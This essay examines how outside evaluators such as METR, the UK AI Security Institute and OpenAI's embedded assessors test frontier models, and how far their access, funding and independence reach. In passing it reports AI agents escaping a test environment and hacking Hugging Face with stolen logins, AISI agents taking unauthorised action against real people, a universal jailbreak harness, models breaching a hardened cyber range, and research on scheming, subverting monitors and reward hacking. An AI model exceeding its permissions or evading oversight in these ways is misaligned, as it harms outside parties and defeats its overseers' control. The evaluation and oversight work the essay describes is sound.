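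In the 2025 review, METR could say that the redactions were minor and reasonable. In 2026 it recorded Anthropic's justification without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Deeper access had given METR better evidence, but much of it was also more valuable to competitors and therefore harder to publish.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up AI research. This is a serious argument, since publishing those details could increase the risk that METR was studying, but it doesn't explain why only METR should see the evidence. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's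 suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators read the full report without making it public.

METR had already learned from private access that a public report could mislead without being false. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two.

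METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. The public statement was therefore only narrowly correct for that indicator, which few readers would have guessed. METR thought the wording understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

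Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' assessment. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The difference between "not yet two" and "roughly two" therefore mattered, because a developer's commitments can depend on which side of a threshold it says it is on.

### What METR could judge without building a frontier model

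Much of METR's best work at Anthropic was ordinary scientific criticism. It noticed that a survey lacked a suitable answer for people who thought the risk was very small, and that a public summary was more reassuring than the private figures behind it. It knew from its own randomized trials on programmers' productivity that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. None of this required experience training a frontier model, although METR needed access to the private version of the August report to see the problem with it.

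Access to internal models also changed the answer to the main question. According to Mowshowitz, including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. It also made it less plausible that Anthropic had made one sudden jump and then carried on at its old pace, which someone could still argue from the public models alone. He also says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's change of mind after seeing private evidence is some support for the claim about access, even if others can't inspect that evidence.

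METR's success is weaker evidence about the practitioner claim, because it does not show that people who had never trained a model could have done as well. METR was recruiting machine-learning engineers by 2024, and an Anthropic employee joined it in 2026.

METR still relied on Anthropic's staff to supply the scores for unreleased models and explain what the internal measurements meant. In the May review, METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees whose survey answers had implied higher risk. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. Midway through the autumn assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

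Evaluators who had built frontier models might have found the internal measurements easier to interpret, but their experience would not necessarily have settled the hardest question, which was how much of the acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on this. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

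Anthropic had assumed that AI would automate AI research before it automated other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons. In the May review, METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it also lacked the necessary knowledge of weapons or cybersecurity.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young to support much of the current talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody, inside or outside the developers, has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and developers rarely make claims precise enough for an outsider to confirm or refute. If she is right, an embedded evaluator can add informed judgement, but its approval should carry less weight than a financial auditor's.

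### Funding and ties to developers

Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that donations pay for METR's evaluations. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. The money will pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and research on how models' abilities are changing, among other projects. With this support, METR doesn't need fees from developers to stay in business, so it avoids the most obvious problem with auditors whose clients pay them.

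Developers give METR free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data in the Anthropic assessment. METR could presumably buy tokens if a developer stopped providing them, but it cannot buy a company's confidential records or interviews with its researchers. The prospect of losing that access therefore puts more pressure on METR, which acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

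The career ties are close too. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and asked a colleague who had no such conflict to review that person's work. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on staff reporting such discussions, and it cannot stop evaluators from hoping to work at a developer one day. Embedding may strengthen these ties, since the six evaluators now share a workplace with people whose judgement they have to question.

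By September 2026 METR's connections had become a political issue. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to developers and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe.

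One example concerned METR's work on an OpenAI security incident. A lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. METR also said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluate models.

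The timing of Christiano's appointment rebuts the charge that the investigator was judging a company that their spouse helped oversee at the time. It does not show whether the couple already expected the appointment, and the wider problem of a small professional circle remains. The reply about expertise is reasonable, but it supports using such evaluators with safeguards and is no reason to think their ties are harmless.

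The two complaints also imply different errors. Someone who came to AI through worries about catastrophe might exaggerate a danger, whereas someone with friends or job prospects at a developer might play it down. Neither pattern is obvious in METR's reviews of Anthropic. METR repeatedly agreed that the catastrophic risk from particular models was low, but it also found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and challenged the company's public wording in November.

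Those criticisms are better evidence of METR's independence than the headline finding of the November assessment. Amodei had already argued that AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Investors may well have welcomed the news that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast.

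## The UK AI Security Institute: a government evaluator with no frontier model of its own

Unlike METR, which is funded by donations, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. AISI calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe and beneficial. It doesn't build frontier models, but it has public money, help from the UK's security services and early access to many developers' models. These advantages should make it the outside evaluator most likely to match the developers at testing.

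### Who works there and what they can do

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written during its first year or so, AISI described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector.

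Some of that talent came from developers. Geoffrey Irving, an early research director, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung had worked at OpenAI before joining AISI, and the government promoted her to vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's results therefore show what an organisation can do without building a frontier model, but not what it could do if none of its staff had worked for a company that builds one.

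AISI also does some training of its own. It lists fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of task, among the methods it uses to find the limit of a model's abilities. This is the kind of experience the practitioner claim requires, but it falls far short of training a frontier model from scratch. An evaluator can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer allows it.

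### Breaking into a hardened network

AISI's most striking results come from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. An early range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines on a simulated company network. AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step hacking test. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between the two versions.

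The Last Ones is weakly defended, and its designers planted the weaknesses that an attacker needs. Success therefore shows that a model can find and follow a planted route. To test whether a model could find its own way in, AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy with SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy has stronger defences and no planted route, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

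Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research networks each have their own system for managing accounts. The model starts on an attacker's machine that can reach the network but has no login. AISI tells it only its goal, which is to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.

AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off and published the results on 1 December 2026. The run counts below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), and the times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

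| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Even with twelve successes out of twelve, the true success rate could be as low as about 74% at the usual 95% confidence level if the runs were independent, which would still be alarming. The models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

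Zorz also reports that a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. The people who designed and reviewed the range had missed this weakness, which let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the error alone doesn't explain why the newer models succeeded. But nobody yet knows how often the newer models would have got in from the starting position AISI intended.

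Other features made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company. Automated software protected the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off some Windows protections because they didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked patches released from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual today. But a better harness, a larger budget or a human guide might have made the models more effective.

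To create this test, AISI mostly needed to know how to build and defend networks. It got part of that knowledge from SpecterOps and the National Cyber Security Centre, and would not have gained it by training a language model. The results so far cover only OpenAI's models, but AISI expects to test other developers' models.

### How much to let a model spend

In an earlier set of range tests, AISI raised the budget for each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and performance improved by up to 59%. OpenAI cites this result in its playbook and notes that performance was still rising at the highest budget AISI tried. With more tokens, a model can try another route after a dead end and repair a tool that failed.

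GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy. If AISI had kept the old limit of 10 million, it would probably have cut off most of those runs and recorded them as failures. An evaluator that stops runs too soon can therefore report that a dangerous model is harmless, even if it does everything else well.

Larger token budgets are affordable. According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, a 100-million-token range test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models whose weights anyone can download. At the median price, a dozen runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. The specialists who build the range and read the logs surely cost far more. A lack of computing power is therefore a weak reason to leave this kind of test to developers.

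If performance is still improving when the money runs out, the evaluator has to decide when it is reasonable to stop. That depends on which attacker it is considering, since a hostile state can spend far more than a petty criminal. A government body can judge this better than METR or the developers because it can draw on secret information about what real attackers do.

### What AISI found and what OpenAI supplied

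Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards with a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many requests. OpenAI doesn't say whether its own staff already knew of the attack, but if they had, they would presumably have blocked it before AISI tested the safeguards. The finding is therefore fairly good evidence against the builder claim.

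AISI tested the jailbreak on malicious cyber requests that OpenAI provided. This saves time and ensures that both sides agree on what counts as a forbidden request, but it also lets the company being tested choose part of the test. If OpenAI had left out some kind of misuse, the results would not have shown whether the jailbreak enabled it.

An evaluator also has to test whatever version of a model it receives. In December 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1, run before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that the version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The evaluators changed their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher.

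The two institutes' security tests also ranked o1 differently. On AISI's tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best older model. On the American institute's 40 public challenges, o1 came first with 45%, compared with 35% for the next best model. These results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differed and the institutes may have repaired o1 differently. But a developer could have drawn either a reassuring or a worrying headline from them, depending on which result it chose. The institutes needed OpenAI to give them a properly working version of o1 to learn how it would have performed.

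### Testing OpenAI's model with OpenAI's tool

AISI used OpenAI's Codex to build the harness that applied its jailbreak to GPT-5.5. The harness kept the attack going over many turns, even after the model had blocked a request. OpenAI's own tool thus helped expose a weakness in the company's safeguards. Using Codex also made the test realistic, since a skilled criminal could use it too.

The arrangement becomes more awkward if evaluators depend on it. OpenAI can change Codex or its underlying model, and AISI might then be unable to repeat its test. OpenAI could also restrict Codex's use for security work, even for good reasons, and leave AISI with a weaker tool. An evaluator that works through a developer's servers may also reveal its methods to the company it is testing.

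OpenAI suggests that evaluators could use an open-source harness, such as the command-line version of Codex, to compare several developers' models under the same conditions. But a harness designed around OpenAI's models may bring out less of what competitors' models can do. In a test of dangerous abilities, that would make the competitors' models look safer than they are.

Because the code of that version is public, an evaluator can inspect it and keep a fixed copy. It can also run each model in both the developer's harness and its own, and publish both scores. The developer's harness isn't always the best one, since METR once got a much better result from an OpenAI model in METR's own harness than in Codex. Developers' tools are convenient for AISI, but it can fall back on Inspect, its own open-source framework, which other governments' institutes use and to which METR has moved its tests.

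AISI will find it harder to do without frontier models. It spent two weeks using several of them to look for mistakes in a copy of its research platform. The models found a previously unknown fault that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. As models get better at this work, an evaluator that refuses to use them will have weaker security and slower research than one that uses them.

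### An incident during AISI's own tests

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. The institute had been running a cyber challenge with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

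AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and deserves some credit for disclosing it a week later. Still, a government body charged with finding dangerous behaviour had let that behaviour reach the public, and its own staff were the ones who noticed. Testing under permissive conditions is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the evaluator must be at least as good at containing models as at provoking them, and few outsiders can check whether AISI is.

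### Access by goodwill

AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model, so it relies on the goodwill of developers. It also relies on the goodwill of the United States, as became clear in September 2026 when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, says the reason was to make sure US systems were secure before the models were shared with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", for the same request.

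The developers also had some say. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the administration dropped its request in October. AISI had lost access for 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

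AISI divides its testing into three tiers. Light, automated tests are done within a few days. Standard tests, with manual elicitation and new attacks, take one to two weeks. The most thorough tests, which can include experiments on whether a model helps people do harm, take several weeks. A seventeen-day interruption could therefore use up all the time available before a launch. Even without an interruption, AISI's access to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which lasted less than a week, was long enough only for the light tests or a hurried version of the standard ones.

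If developers stopped cooperating with AISI, it could still buy access to released models like any other customer, and it could test models with downloadable weights without anyone's permission. By AISI's measurements, recent open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. But AISI would lose the early warning and the chance to test closed models with their safeguards switched off.

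Voluntary access also gives developers an incentive to refuse testing. OpenAI's models are the only ones with published Zero Energy results, and those results made news because they were alarming. A company that had refused to take part would have avoided the headlines. There's no sign that any company refused, but a law requiring every developer to submit its models would at least treat cooperative and uncooperative developers alike.

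### A government with other interests

In an early account, AISI presented the absence of conflicts of interest as one of the main benefits of outside evaluation. AISI is publicly funded, so it avoids the conflicts that come with being paid by developers. But it also described evaluators in that account as constructive partners of the developers, and it has since signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to criticise.

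The government that runs AISI also wants resources from these companies. On 24 October 2026 it announced a package of AI spending. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in resources for a new biosecurity laboratory. Radar Digital's *UK announces £600 million for AI and biosecurity* (2026) describes the contribution as technology credits, alongside £100 million of public money. The credits cost the companies less than cash would, but they still give ministers a reason to stay on good terms with two developers whose models AISI tests.

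The pressure could grow if AISI takes on more work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build up Britain's AI assurance industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They make a reasonable case that no other public body is better placed. But an institute responsible for an industry's growth may find it harder to report that the industry's methods don't work.

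An AISI evaluator who used to work at OpenAI may trust old colleagues too much, or may know exactly where to look for problems. Developers also pay more than AISI, which makes a later move to one tempting. Cooling-off rules would limit such moves but could make it harder for AISI to recruit.

AISI's published results show no sign of this. Its report on Zero Energy was bad news about two of OpenAI's most capable models, and came out little more than a month after the announcement of the laboratory. But published results are only part of the evidence, and in the o1 exercise AISI chose not to publish its findings on biology. Secrecy is often sensible in that field, and a piece by Canada's institute, discussed in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), recommends withholding such details. But secrecy also means the public has to trust a government's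 judgement about what to leave out, much as it has to trust Anthropic's redactions of METR's work.

### The American centre

The US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When it tested o1 in 2024, it could call on experts from the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, a range of knowledge no developer could easily assemble.

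Its troubles in 2026 show what can happen when a government treats ties to a developer as disqualifying. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, left as director in April after less than a week. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), citing the Washington Post, says officials reportedly pushed him out because he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A director who had recently worked for a developer would have a real conflict of interest when judging its models. But by this account officials objected to Anthropic in particular, and might have kept a director who came from a company they favoured.

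His successor, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent much of his career in government research. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Fall's departure in July, which again left the centre without a permanent head. Fall gave no public reason.

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). The same story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the centre as tiny and says it has stopped publishing its research. Without publications, outsiders can't tell whether the White House has influenced the centre's findings,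 or whether the centre still has the skill to produce them.

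## OpenAI's four outside assessors and the terms they work under

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress and stronger outside assessment. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to his company too. Two months later OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the assessors' tasks and a protocol for their work. The pilot had barely begun by early December, so for now the contract terms are more informative than any findings.

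### The case for testing unfinished models

The promise followed a serious accident that OpenAI disclosed in July. A large group of its AI agents had got out of their test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

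Apollo Research, founded in 2023, specialises in research on scheming, which it defines as a model covertly subverting its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint, the saved version of a model that the developer is about to release.

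Apollo gives three reasons why this is inadequate. Developers use models internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do harm during that time, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning, and testing the model alone can't reveal these. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

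Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it had been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. The first two reasons are convincing anyway. But OpenAI's own staff already had employee access, and they didn't prevent the Hugging Face break-in. To do better, an embedded outsider would have to ask different questions or be freer to raise the alarm, and both depend heavily on the contract.

### What each team will examine

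Apollo is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
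- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

For the first of two stages, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data, records of changes to training, and behaviour that its monitors had flagged. It also promised computing power and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on testing, internal use and detection.

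METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints from that run and read its transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment covering OpenAI's monitors, which METR had recently stress-tested.

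*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is assessing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has kept for internal use, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many old transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Transluce will publish a report and expects to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027.

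Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. Its researchers will use Goodfire's platform to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and he seems to be right. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a developer fix its training is different from telling the public whether the training is safe. OpenAI nevertheless includes Goodfire among the organisations that will "independently evaluate" its models.

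### Payment and products

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which supplies only the computing power, devices and workspace. METR doesn't take fees for its risk assessments either. OpenAI generally offers all outside assessors compensation, as money or free model use, and lets them decline it, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The compensation never depends on the results, though an evaluator that accepts it still has a reason to want the next contract.

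Three of the four assessors also make products. Apollo sells a monitoring product called Watcher, and Goodfire sells the interpretability platform it is using in the pilot. Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing how AI agents behave, and trains models to help with oversight.

Building these tools probably does improve their evaluations. Transluce has six weeks to read a large number of transcripts, which is what Docent was made for. People who have built a monitor are likely to know what monitors tend to miss. In earlier joint research with OpenAI, Apollo Research showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for. Apollo needed access to models at several stages of training for that research, but it did not need to train a frontier model of its own.

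OpenAI has argued that some tests require infrastructure and expertise that are uncommon outside the major AI companies. When it released gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, it wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model by training it further. It ran these experiments itself for that reason and asked outsiders to review the methods. Their recommendations led OpenAI to change the final procedure, so outsiders could improve even a test that OpenAI thought it was best placed to run. The argument about infrastructure is also weaker when the developer lends evaluators its computers, as OpenAI is doing in the pilot.

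Apollo's products create conflicts of interest too. If Apollo finds that OpenAI's safeguards would miss a scheming model, other companies may become more interested in buying Watcher. But OpenAI is also a potential customer, which gives Apollo a reason to be lenient. Readers cannot know which incentive was stronger. Apollo also helped stress-test OpenAI's anti-scheming training, so it may now have to judge methods it has already worked on.

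Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. The refusal is some evidence of independence. But OpenAI could make another offer, so Goodfire has more to gain than most evaluators from pleasing the company it assesses.

The skill and the conflict of interest come from the same work, so a ban on building products would remove both. A narrower rule would stop Apollo from selling Watcher to OpenAI, and Goodfire from agreeing to a sale of the company, during the assessment and for some time afterwards.

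### Who decides what to look at

The protocol's first clause covers scoping. A developer that chooses the questions can steer evaluators away from its problems, so an assessor needs some freedom to follow the evidence. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the one training run, and even a thorough assessment of one run may reveal little about the next. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI declined, so an unreasonable refusal would do some harm to OpenAI's public reputation.

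The second clause requires a secure, on-site environment. This protects OpenAI's secrets, which removes one of its better reasons for withholding them from assessors. But the assessors depend on OpenAI's equipment and can bring only some of their own tools and tests. A company that owns the devices may also be able to see which files an assessor opens.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible for anyone who will see unreleased models, but this arrangement lets the company being assessed help decide whose conflicts disqualify them. OpenAI might be quicker to see a conflict in a hostile former employee than in a friendly one.

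Another clause covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which are required gaps between working for a company and assessing it, or the reverse. These rules address career ties, and people in this field change jobs often. Three former OpenAI researchers described their careers in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI. Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI, and Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. A cooling-off period can stop assessors from taking a job straight away at a company they have just assessed, but it doesn't address ties between organisations, such as a possible purchase of Goodfire.

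If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the matter with its contact there. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly, so executives who want to launch a product don't necessarily have the final say.

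Transluce calls the committee independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, all but two of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the for-profit company. One of those two is Paul Christiano, who is married to a lead investigator in METR's earlier work for OpenAI, so a dispute with METR could reach a board with ties to both sides. An outside arbitrator would be more convincing.

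### Talking to employees

Employees can tell an evaluator where to look and which official accounts are incomplete. Under the attestation clause, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against errors, since employees may misremember something or speculate about another team's work. Formal confirmation also commits OpenAI to the statement.

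But some important facts may exist only in people's memories, such as a manager ignoring a warning. If OpenAI won't confirm such a fact, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers what an employee said. METR's review of Anthropic in May relied on private correspondence to show that the company had misreported an employee's view. Under a rule like OpenAI's, METR might have needed Anthropic's confirmation to publish that.

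Apollo's conversations are also limited to approved employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee with a safety concern therefore can't discuss it with Apollo in confidence. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally.

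These restrictions came soon after a dispute about this kind of contact. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to Chan, OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

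Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, as part of working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues said they had followed the working norms of the time, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

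The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if they went to a respected evaluator, and it may be unable to explain why without revealing more. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished an employee over contacts it had assigned to him. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have reason to be cautious when they deal with outside assessors.

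That is one argument for the new clause. An employee on the approved list at least knows that the conversation is allowed, and the three researchers themselves called for well-defined procedures for working with outsiders. The clause would protect staff better if it also gave them a confidential way to contact the assessors.

### What the assessors can publish

OpenAI's terms have improved a good deal in a year. In 2025 OpenAI reviewed and approved assessors' publications, with the stated purpose of checking their accuracy and protecting confidential information. The sample contract it released treated both an evaluator's results and the contract's terms as confidential, so an evaluator bound by that wording could have needed permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its publications.

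In the pilot, Transluce has editorial control of its report and has published the main terms. It will document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers when redactions have affected their conclusions.

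Evidence of a serious flaw will often be both confidential and embarrassing. OpenAI could, for instance, sincerely object to publishing the details of a failed monitor and also be relieved that they stayed private. An assessor's right to say that something is missing helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't give them the evidence. Anthropic's redactions of METR's work on AI research showed how much can be withheld.

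OpenAI also prohibits Transluce from publishing results about models that it uses only internally. This fits badly with the reason for embedding evaluators, since Apollo's main worry is about what models do before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so someone with authority over OpenAI should learn of a dangerous internal model, but the public would not. OpenAI could compromise by lifting the restriction once it releases the model. The sample contract from 2025 came close to this, because it counted a model as non-public only if OpenAI had not released it by the proposed publication date.

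The protocol also includes responsible disclosure periods, a practice borrowed from computer security. The evaluator reports a flaw privately and waits before publishing, so the developer can fix it before attackers learn of it. The delay could also hide bad findings from the public until after a product launch, which is a reason to set its length in advance and allow exceptions for urgent dangers.

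### The pilot and Altman's pledge

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of what Altman had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's, while METR's access at Anthropic comes much closer.

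Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. But he thought the pilot failed to meet Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling promises made under an accord with the White House and didn't mention the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company was retreating from it. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

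Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurance, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive models and tools available to the company's researchers. A spokesperson added that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Ahmad's description may well be accurate, since access can be deep but narrow, and starting small is a reasonable way to test the security arrangements. But OpenAI already knows what its employees can see, so it didn't need an industry standard to understand Altman's promise.

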